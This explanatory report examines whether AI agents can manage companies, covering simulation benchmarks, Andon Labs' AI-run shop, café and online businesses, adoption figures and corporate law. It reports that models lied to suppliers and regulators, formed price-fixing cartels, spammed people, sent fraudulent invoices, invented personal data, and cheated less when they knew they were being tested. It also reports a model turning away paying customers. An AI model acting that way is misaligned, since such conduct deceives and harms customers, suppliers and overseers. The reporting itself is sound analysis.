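Simple rules also did badly here. Scripts without access to hidden information, including a disciplined one the researchers wrote by hand, failed in seven of nine runs. In CEO-Bench, by contrast, a simple program won after its designers had tuned it to that benchmark's simulated world.

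Claude Fable 5 scored 90.9, close to the 95.5 of a script that had access to the hidden information. But the scoring formula uses logarithms, which make large differences look small. If the whole gap came from growth in the club's value, the script would have produced almost 60% more growth than Claude. None of the models learned the market's true prices, even after hundreds of rejected offers.

In the original version of Vending-Bench, which had no dishonest suppliers, the human baseline was $844, according to IntuitionLabs. Leading models made thousands of dollars.

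*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2024) describes an older experiment with more mixed results. In this University of Cambridge simulation of the car industry, GPT-4o played chief executive against students and bank executives. It beat the best of them on most measures, including profit, but the game's virtual board fired it sooner because it handled sudden shocks badly.

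These results suggest that AI can beat people who are new to a management game. That is some evidence of ability, since the game is new to the AI too. But AI can read every table and message without getting tired, which matters more in a game than in a company where much of the important information isn't written down. A stronger test would use experienced managers and give them time to learn the simulator.

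### What a simulated company leaves out

Unlike real companies, simulations can be repeated, so researchers can test different managers from the same starting position and with the same events. A 500-day run with Claude Fable 5 costs about $265. Researchers could afford hundreds of runs, but they usually report only a few.

However, more runs only give a more precise measure of performance in the simulated world. These tests mainly cover one part of management, dividing money and people among tasks. The researchers set the goal, usually to make as much money as possible. Employees in YC-Bench have productivity rates but no opinions, and the agent can't hire or fire them. NovaMind's product is only a quality score, so the agent never has to think of a product people might want to buy. CEO-Bench also leaves out legal compliance, security and raising money from investors.

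The fixed end date distorts the results further, because the score is cash on the last day. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run had no customers left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8's lost all of its customers even earlier. These are still two of the three best results, though most owners would want a company that kept its customers. Similarly, the better models in FM-Bench cut long-term investment as the final season approached, which makes sense in a game but not in a company that plans to keep operating.

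Some models also made money in ways that could get a real company into trouble. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier it had been paying about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. When several models competed at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six games. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. The score counts only money, so a model gets no credit for refusing to collude.

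A newer problem is that models may recognise the test. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. The test does include both, so the suspicion was partly right. But treating every problem as a trick may make a model too cautious, so Claude Fable 5.2's low score could understate how well it would run a real shop.

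Recognising a test could also make a model look better than it is. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told at the start of the instructions that the task was part of a test of its behaviour. The experiment was small and used a single task, but it is a reason to doubt that a model that behaves honestly in a simulated company would do so in a real one.

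*MiniCorp* (2026) points out that workplace tests tend to be either realistic or long, but not both. Some use real professional work but end after one task, such as writing a document. Others span years but reduce the company to an abstract financial model.

For these reasons, failure in a simulation is usually more informative than success. An agent that can't avoid the bad clients in a pool of six is probably not ready to manage a real company alone, unless the surrounding software is at fault. An agent that makes millions at NovaMind has shown it can analyse data and plan spending, but it may still be unable to find real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models start online businesses with real money, the businesses on display had each made zero to four sales, and all had lost money.

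## How have AI systems done with real businesses?

AI agents have run office vending machines at a profit, but the best-known trials with shops, cafés and online businesses have all lost money. Most of these trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses. The agents can do a surprising amount of a manager's work, including hiring staff, getting permits and negotiating deals. But they make expensive mistakes and have struggled to find enough customers.

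### Vending machines

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to sell, set prices and took requests from staff over Slack, while people restocked the shop. According to Anthropic, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800 in roughly a month.

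Claudius lost money mainly by being too obliging. It bought metal cubes at customers' request and sold them below cost. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Andon Labs charged them a fee for help with ordering and physical tasks, so at least some of the human labour counted as a cost.

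Results improved with newer models and better software. Anthropic added a second AI as chief executive to make Claudius more disciplined, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A simple rule that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more. By the end of 2025, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to Andon Labs' own history of its experiments, as summarised in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026).

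However, one vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters "systematically manipulated the bot" into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An office vending machine is also about the easiest kind of shop to run, because it needs no shop assistants and its customers walk past every day.

### A shop in San Francisco

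Andon Labs tried something harder in April 2026, when it opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. It told Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to open a shop and make a profit.

Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates by email and phone. The shelves hold books (including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*), candles, prints, games and branded merchandise. *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* (Keegan, 2026) also mentions tungsten cubes, the kind of product that had lost Claudius so much money.

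The shop has made sales but no profit. Slashdot's headline about a September visit by the news site SFGate was "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". One visit is weak evidence of how many customers the shop has, but Andon Labs also says the shop is losing money, and cites high rent and wages. Luna was not responsible for the rent, because Andon Labs had signed the lease. A good manager might have advised against opening a gift shop there.

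In August, Luna became known for firing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it, so it kept giving warnings and arranging extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

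Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. The case suggests that Luna was bad at enforcing its own rules and that people at Andon Labs still did some of the managing. It is poor evidence that AI managers would be ruthless.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by an AI agent called Mona that first ran on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee and take instructions over Slack.

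Mona handled the opening well. It arranged electricity and internet, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers (Landymore, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, 2026). It also advertised for baristas. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that about 30 people applied, some with PhDs, but Mona chose to interview Kajetan Grzelczak, who had four years' experience making coffee. This seems like a sensible choice.

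PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes two unusual deals Mona made. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks. If that includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of the total.

After a few weeks, Mona had made about $5,700 in sales but had used up more than $16,000 of its original $21,000 budget. Andon Labs hoped that most of this went on set-up costs. That was reasonable, because one of the first bills was a $13,000 deposit, which would explain most of the fall if it came from the same budget.

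But the café did not recover. Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited in June and saw a screen showing 18,486 kronor left of an initial 300,000 (about $28,000). It is unclear why this starting figure is higher than the earlier one. By then Andon Labs had switched Mona to GPT-5.5, which checked the stock much more closely, but most of the menu was still unavailable that day.

According to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days by November. If the average customer spent 100 kronor, it was taking in less than 1,000 kronor a day, down from more than 3,000 in the first two weeks. On many days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in. Andon Labs had presumably put in more money, since 18,486 kronor would not have covered five months of bills.

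### Online businesses

An online business has no shop rent and no baristas to supervise, so it should suit AI better. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) tested this crudely. It gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None of them had made any money after 72 hours.

Some of the agents behaved very badly. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Almost every agent chose to be inactive for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

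Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench used newer models and stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. The trial began on 30 November 2026 and lasted 77 hours. Andon Labs published the results on 5 December.

The models had to think of their own business ideas. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, lists what they had to work with: a US bank account, a debit card, a payment system, web hosting, email, a browser and the ability to start further agents. There were four main rules:

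- Businesses could not approach strangers who had shown no interest.
- Refunds had to be easy.
- Products had to reach the customer within 24 hours.
- The product had to be something that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average costs per business | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
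| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because the benchmark ranks models by average profit, and Astra spent the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. It also applied the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay, including a Santa actor who could have met the deadline.

According to Andon Labs, Astra calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026) reports Andon Labs' view that Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data. The conclusion was still correct, since a model that did nothing would have lost no money and won. As in the simulations, the end date distorted the result. A business that expects to close in 77 hours has little reason to pay for advertising that might bring customers next month.

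Most owners would probably prefer Claude's results. Four of its five businesses had at least one paying customer. It took in $316 from energy reports that builders need for permits, and $338 from funeral programmes printed the same day. But the funeral business made only two sales and had the largest loss of all 15 businesses, which Andon Labs lists as $503. It must therefore have spent about $841, or $420 per order, while each order brought in $169 on average.

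All the sales came through Google Ads. About 1.7% of the clicks on Claude's ads led to a purchase, compared with roughly 4% for a typical business run by people. If Claude had reached 4% with the same spending, its revenue would have been about $1,640 and its five businesses would have lost only about $70 in total, which would have beaten Astra. This estimate is a little optimistic, because extra orders cost money to fulfil and a new website may not be able to match an established one. But it suggests Claude was closer to breaking even than its 11 sales might imply. Andon Labs also concludes that the best models are getting close to running a profitable business, though they can't do it yet.

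These figures leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. Bottleneck Labs' agents cost about $400 each to run for three days. At that rate, running the 15 businesses would have cost about $6,000, more than twice their combined recorded loss of $2,742. The models and software were different, so this is only a rough guide. The rate works out to about $133 a day, a bit less than half what the median American general manager earns per calendar day. A large shop could easily afford that but a tiny business could not, so AI management may make more sense for companies that already have plenty of customers.

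### Forgetting

Many of the mistakes came from poor memory. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said Mona forgot its old orders once they dropped out of the window. That may be why the café ended up with 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees, and booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff.

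Ordinary software could prevent many of these problems. A stock list would have shown that the café had enough gloves, and a shared calendar would have warned the staff about the event. But records only help if the agent checks them. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) says the staff handbook at Andon Market "disappeared" from the working memory of Luna, the AI, though Luna could find the attendance policy once someone told it to search. A human manager who hadn't read the handbook for months would probably still remember that lateness was against the rules.

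### Poor commercial judgement

Other mistakes would have happened even with a perfect memory. Claudius quoted prices for the metal cubes without first finding out what they cost. Luna could see what was on its shelves, and Claude could see how much the funeral business was spending on ads.

A rule about checking costs can prevent mistakes like Claudius's, but decisions about stock and advertising are harder to improve because the right choice is often unclear even afterwards. After two sales of funeral programmes, Claude had almost no way to tell whether the next $100 of advertising would bring in one order or none. It might have been best to stop at once, change the advertisement or raise the price. More months of trading would help, as would pooled records from many similar AI-run businesses.

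### Customers who fight back

The Wall Street Journal's reporters deliberately tried to outwit the machine, which few people would bother to do with a human shopkeeper. However, a real company can't avoid fraudsters and hard bargainers.

Because copies of an AI share the same weaknesses, a story that persuades one AI shopkeeper to give away its stock may work on all the others until the developer fixes the problem. A company could limit the damage by letting the AI set prices only above cost, or by making a person approve large discounts. Such limits seem sensible, but they mean the AI controls less of the business.

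### Depending on people

An agent can order almost anything, even though it can't see or touch most of what it orders. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona, an AI agent, bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When staff explained the problem, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones were going off. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

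On another occasion, Mona arranged a 5 a.m. delivery without realising that the driver had no key to the building. These problems come from not knowing the place, and a new human manager would solve most of them by walking round it once. Cameras, better descriptions of the premises and staff who point out problems would all help an AI.

Legal dependence on people is harder to remove. Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works at Andon Market, with guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Even a website can require a person, because signing up for many services means identifying yourself and accepting terms. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Astra refused to accept terms of service on behalf of a business and made 21 requests for human help. Claude refused to enter a false birth date, but Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. Gemini also completed tasks that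 the other models passed to a person.

Neon therefore looked the most independent partly because it was willing to lie. An owner who rewards an AI for needing less help could inadvertently encourage lying. Qwen's invoices came about similarly, after email providers had blocked its spam. Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Such dishonesty from a manager can cost a company far more than a wasted order of napkins, so for some owners it would be a better reason than the losses to keep AI out of the job.

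### Would people have done better?

New businesses often lose money under human managers too. Sanganee (2026), in *AV! Medina lider milliontab*, reports that a play café owned by the Danish pop star Medina lost about 1.56 million Danish kroner and closed after about a year. That is several times what Mona had lost by June. But one failed celebrity café shows only that people can do very badly. We would need to know how ordinary managers do with the same budget, premises and rules, and none of these trials included a human manager for comparison.

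Andon Labs could easily test how people would do on Make Me a Million-Bench by giving 15 of them $1,000 and 77 hours each under the same rules. Many of them would probably lose money too, because three days is very little time to think of a product, build a website and find customers. The test is closer to founding a company than to managing one. Most managers never have to come up with a business idea, and an AI that is bad at that could still be good at running an established shop.

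The short trials may also have disadvantaged Claude in particular. A builder who needs one energy report may come back for another, and those later sales would need no advertising. This doesn't apply to the shop and the café, which had months to win regular customers. The café seems to have become less busy over time.

Some of the trials used outdated models. Luna was still running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, though researchers had tested the much stronger Claude Fable 5 in a simulated company by June. Andon Labs says its shop and café have improved noticeably with better models and expects them to make a profit eventually. Vending machines did become profitable as models improved. But switching Mona to GPT-5.5 did not make the café profitable, and Make Me a Million-Bench used some of the best models available, so old models can't explain all the losses.

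It is unclear how far to trust Andon Labs, the company behind most of the trials. In September, it opened Pion, the platform that runs its AI businesses, to outsiders through a waiting list, so it benefits if people believe that AI can run companies. Funny failures also bring it attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except as a "marketing tool" for Andon Labs.

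This is a good reason to be careful with its anecdotes and its optimism. It is a weaker reason to doubt the losses, since reporting them does little to promote the product. Publicity should also have helped the shop and the café. Mona told a visitor that people come for the novelty, and a chain of a thousand AI-run cafés could not rely on novelty to attract customers.

Putting an AI in charge of an established company would answer several of these objections, because the company would already have customers, suppliers and experienced staff, and its past accounts would provide a baseline for comparison. The start-up Skyfall AI plans to buy a company and do this, but there don't seem to be any results yet. Even with a baseline, one company's good or bad year could be luck. A more convincing trial would put an AI in charge of ten randomly chosen shops out of 20 similar ones for a year, much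 as the Indian experiment gave consultants to randomly chosen factories.

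## How quickly are companies giving management to AI, and does the law allow it?

A quarter of American businesses now use AI, but very few seem to let it manage. Companies cut many managers in 2025 and 2026, though apparently mostly for reasons other than AI taking over their decisions. The law requires companies to have human directors, but those directors can leave most of the managing to software.

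### How many companies use AI

The figure of a quarter comes from a Census Bureau survey, which Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Figures from before November 2025 are much lower, partly because the question has changed. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Bureau used to ask firms about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function. A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements might have answered no to the old question but yes to the new one.

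| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI | 18% (around the end of 2025) | 25% (reported December 2026) |
| US employees using AI at work daily | 13% (February 2026) | 16% (August 2026) |
| US employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 50% (February 2026) | 53% (August 2026) |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | About 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) |
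| Large companies expanding their use of AI agents in at least one function | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Smaller companies doing the same | 22% (2025) | 22% (2026) |

The employee figures are Gallup's February results, as reported in Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026). The last three rows come from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), and the split by company size appears in FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026). "Large" means at least $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey surveys people at companies around the world, so its percentages don't describe American businesses as a whole.

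The first row gives a two-person firm the same weight as Walmart. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of the Census survey, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. But 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales.

Businesses have also become good at predicting how quickly they will adopt AI. TechInformed (2026) describes a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared businesses' plans with what they did. In 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, slightly over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. AI use seems to be spreading steadily rather than in a rush.

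AI has barely affected profits. Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents say AI has made them more productive, yet the share of companies seeing any effect on profit did not change in a year. Gallup finds that the benefits are mostly in individual tasks, not wider systems of work. A manager who writes a report in one hour instead of three saves two hours, but the company earns nothing extra unless the manager uses that time well.

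None of these surveys distinguishes an owner who asks a chatbot for advice from one who lets an agent run the business. Nobody seems to publish a count of AI-run companies, and the best-known examples are still experiments such as Andon Labs' shop and café.

### Are managers losing their jobs to AI?

Several large technology companies have cut their number of managers. In September 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced that the company would raise its ratio of other staff to managers by at least 15% within about six months. If the number of other staff stayed the same, that would mean about 13% fewer managers. Amazon then cut about 14,000 office jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. The October announcement mentioned AI, but Jassy said days later that AI was not really driving the cuts, "not right now". He blamed the layers of management that Amazon had added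 as it grew.

Google told its staff in August 2025 that it had 35% fewer managers of very small teams than a year earlier, according to CNBC. Many of the managers who lost their teams stayed at the company. The German drug company Bayer has removed thousands of management jobs since 2024 under a plan to let teams run themselves, which did not depend on AI.

The payments company Block is a more likely case of AI replacing staff. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cut the staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000 and said that AI tools let smaller, flatter teams do more. But Block had also hired very quickly during the pandemic, and most of the people it cut were not managers.

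Announcements like these rarely make clear which of several things happened:

| What happened | Has AI replaced the manager? |
|---|---|
| Software assigns the shifts that a supervisor used to assign | Yes, for that decision |
| AI answers the customers, so the call centre and its manager both go | No, AI replaced the team |
| One manager takes over two teams | No, though AI may help the remaining manager cope |
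| The company cuts a layer to save money | No |

Larger teams explain much of the fall in the number of managers, and they don't require AI to make any decisions. According to Gallup, the average American manager had 10.9 direct reports in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025. At those averages, a company with 1,200 staff to supervise would need about 110 managers in 2024 and 99 in 2025, a cut of a tenth.

Revelio Labs, which analyses job advertisements, found that those for middle managers fell by about 40% between April 2022 and late 2024. The fall began before ChatGPT was released, and American job openings of all kinds fell by about a third over roughly the same period. Companies were also removing layers of management in the 1980s and 1990s, so doing so now is by itself poor evidence that AI is replacing managers.

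Employers seldom cite AI as a reason for layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, counted about 1.2 million announced job cuts in the United States in 2025. Employers attributed about 55,000 of them, or under 5%, to AI. These figures cover all jobs, not only managers'. Employers also may not be candid, since a company with falling sales has good reason to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient.

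In October 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that by the end of 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure and remove more than half of their middle managers. This has almost certainly not happened. In McKinsey's survey, as reported in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, only 14% of respondents at companies using AI said it had contributed to any overall fall in staff over the past year. A year earlier, 32% had expected one. Now 39% expect a fall in the coming year, but last year's overestimate is a good reason to discount that number.

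### Software that already manages people

Companies have automated the supervision of low-paid workers more than any other part of management. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for software that assigns, monitors or rates people's work. Much of this software is simple and long predates today's AI models.

For the OECD's *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed managers at more than 6,000 companies. About 90% of the American companies used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with 79% in four large European countries and 40% in Japan. Even a program that only records working hours counts as such a tool. Of the managers surveyed, 28% worried that it was unclear who would answer for a wrong decision.

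The Verge reported in 2019 that Amazon's warehouse system tracked each worker's speed and could generate warnings and even dismissals without a supervisor's input, though supervisors could override it. At one Baltimore warehouse, Amazon dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year.

In these systems, people choose the targets and the software applies them. An AI running Amazon would need much better judgement than a program that compares a worker's speed with a target. So the wide use of algorithmic management shows that companies will give software power over people when it saves money, but it is weak evidence about whether they will let software set the goals.

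European law has started to limit management by AI. With some exceptions, the EU's data protection rules give people the right not to be subject to important decisions that software makes alone. A directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone who works through an app.

### Why adoption could take decades

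In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. They distinguish four steps that people often treat as one: researchers give AI a new ability, developers turn it into a reliable product, people and companies start using it, and then they reorganise their work around it. Each step has its own speed, and laboratory progress directly speeds up only the first.

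The main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, because they kept the old layout, in which one central shaft drove every machine. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work. This took about forty years.

A company that gave every manager a chatbot but kept the same reporting lines, budgets and approval rules would be like a factory that replaced its steam engine with a single large electric motor but kept the same layout. McKinsey's flat profit figure is consistent with this account. Tara Balakrishnan, an associate partner at McKinsey, writes that the limit is increasingly how much change an organisation can absorb.

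Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI by specifying what it should do, monitoring it and stepping in. That is close to management, so managers' share of the work might grow in the future they predict. They think markets will reward this control, because a company whose AI causes a disaster loses customers and draws scrutiny from regulators.

In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argues that companies would take on AI models very quickly if the models really were as good as human employees. He reasons that an AI could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and that hiring one would carry less risk than hiring a stranger. He therefore sees slow adoption as a sign that AI still lacks something, and rejects the idea that slow organisations are holding it back.

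For management, Patel's explanation fits the present evidence better. An AI that orders 3,000 rubber gloves for a café is not ready for companies to adopt as a manager. The slow adoption of AI managers therefore doesn't yet show how fast companies would adopt good ones. For tasks that AI already does well, such as writing and programming, the gap between use and profit is better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation.

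People who expect a quick handover also argue that new companies can organise themselves around AI from the first day, just as new factories could be built around small motors. But new companies start small. If every company founded from now on were run by AI, and each year's new companies took 2% of all jobs and kept them, AI-run companies would have only 20% of jobs after ten years.

AI could also help to install itself. It could write down how a company works, connect old software to new, and test its own decisions against past ones before anyone relied on them. Consultants now charge a great deal for this work and take months to do it. This reply is stronger because it addresses the slowest step in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. It does not address obstacles that depend on permission, such as the need for a regulator's approval or a board that doesn't want to give up control.

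### What company law requires

The Delaware Code requires every director of a corporation to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. Only directors can sit on board committees, so an AI can't do that either. But the board only has to direct the company, and the rule doesn't stop the people who manage it from using software to set prices, choose suppliers or plan budgets.

The rules for officers, such as the chief executive, don't mention natural persons. Officers can have whatever titles and duties the company's bylaws or board set. But the same passage refers to officers as persons who may die or resign, so a court probably wouldn't accept an AI as one. A board could easily avoid the question by giving a person the title and letting the AI make the decisions.

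Directors must vote on some decisions themselves. A merger, for example, normally needs the board's approval before shareholders vote on it. An AI could find the target, negotiate the price and draft the resolution, but the directors would still have to approve the merger.

The UK's *Companies Act 2006* is looser in one respect, since it requires only one director to be a natural person. If a company has none, the government can order it to appoint one within one to three months, and ignoring the order is a criminal offence. According to the official notes to the Act, the other directors can be any legal person, including another company. An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot be a director. Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015 that would require all directors to be human, with limited exceptions, but according to the law firm Burness Paull, companies can still have corporate directors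 for now.

British directors also have a legal duty to exercise independent judgement. A director who did whatever an AI recommended without thinking about it would probably break that duty, but somebody would have to notice and sue for it to be enforced.

### Who pays when the AI is wrong?

When a company's AI harms someone, the company usually pays, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

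Directors can be personally liable if they breach their duties to the company, which in Delaware come mainly from court decisions. Two cases suggest how those duties might apply to AI. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of a company after a two-hour meeting, with hardly any documents to read. In *Caremark* (1996), a lower Delaware court said directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system for reporting serious problems to them. Directors who let an AI run the company and never asked for reports would risk being held liable.

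But the risk is smaller than it sounds. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware let companies protect their directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, and most large companies do. Directors also have legal protection when they rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. It is unclear whether an AI's advice qualifies. The provision refers to an expert as a "person", which an AI is not, but an AI's report might count as a company record, or a human officer could sign it.

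### Delaware's plan for AI-run companies

Delaware may soon allow AI to manage a company openly. In July 2025 the state announced a plan to test AI agents in corporate governance, and in June 2026 a committee produced a draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026). The bill would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" (AIC), whose manager must be an AI agent.

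Each AIC would have exactly one owner, either a person or an ordinary Delaware business. The AI would run the business, keep a signed record of its every action, and stay within the owner's stated purpose. The owner could change how the AI works or close the company at any time. If the AI stopped working, the owner would have to manage the company and find a new AI within 30 days. An AIC could do any lawful business except banking. In the terms used here, an AIC is an AI-run company because people still choose its purpose.

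At first, AICs would exist only within a 30-month trial. A committee including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, or their deputies, would approve each one, and applicants would have to show that they could shut the AI down.

The bill would presume that an AI knows any fact it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable results of its actions. A company therefore could not easily escape a fraud claim by arguing that software has no intentions. If a model was trained on much of the internet, the facts it is presumed to know could include nearly every published law and safety warning.

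The most disputed part is the owner's protection from liability. Suppose an AIC with $200,000 causes $1 million of damage. If it had enough capital at the time, the owner would generally not have to cover the other $800,000. There are exceptions for fraud, wilful law-breaking, and business that the owner should have known was outside the stated purpose. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the protection looked too generous.

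The draft is unclear about how much it protects owners. Another provision requires the owner to keep adding money so that the company always has enough capital, and lets creditors enforce this. A $1 million judgment would leave the company in the example with far too little capital, so if the provision is read literally, the owner might have to pay after all. But the draft also protects owners from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution". Legislators would need to settle which provision takes priority.

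Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) defend the plan in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, arguing that autonomous businesses will appear whether or not the law allows them, and that it is better to have them in a form that people can identify and sue than to drive them offshore. This is a reasonable argument for registration and capital requirements, but a much weaker one for protecting owners, since a business could still hide offshore.

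Both writers also have an interest in the plan. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the work with industry, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that she told the state's AI commission a new type of company would hugely benefit Delaware's revenues. Company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue.

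*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the legislature. Spotlight Delaware expects that to happen in 2027. In October, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, demanded documents about the plan and warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on what states may do.

### States that want to keep AI out

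Other states are moving in the opposite direction. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine that have introduced or passed bills denying AI legal personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed theirs between 2022 and 2024, and Tennessee's became law in April 2026. Oklahoma's House approved such a bill by 94 votes to 2, but the state passed few AI laws this year, and the bill's sponsor hopes to bring back some of his ideas.

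A law that says AI isn't a person doesn't necessarily stop it from managing a company. Tennessee's law excludes AI from the meaning of "person" and "natural person" in the state's statutes, which would keep it out of any post reserved for a person. But a human officer could still follow an AI's advice on everything.

Ohio and Missouri have considered going further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would ban AI from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any company and make any such appointment void. Missouri's bill has nearly the same ban. Ohio's bill would also make the owner or user of an AI responsible for harm it causes, and require owners to supervise any AI that could affect people's welfare or property. The Ohio bill was still in a House committee in April 2026.

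| Rule | Who can hold the top position? | Who pays for harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | Human directors only | The company, and sometimes directors |
| UK company | At least one human director | The company, and sometimes directors |
| Delaware's proposed AIC | An AI manager with one owner | The company, and the owner in some cases |
| Ohio's proposed ban | People only | The AI's owner or user |

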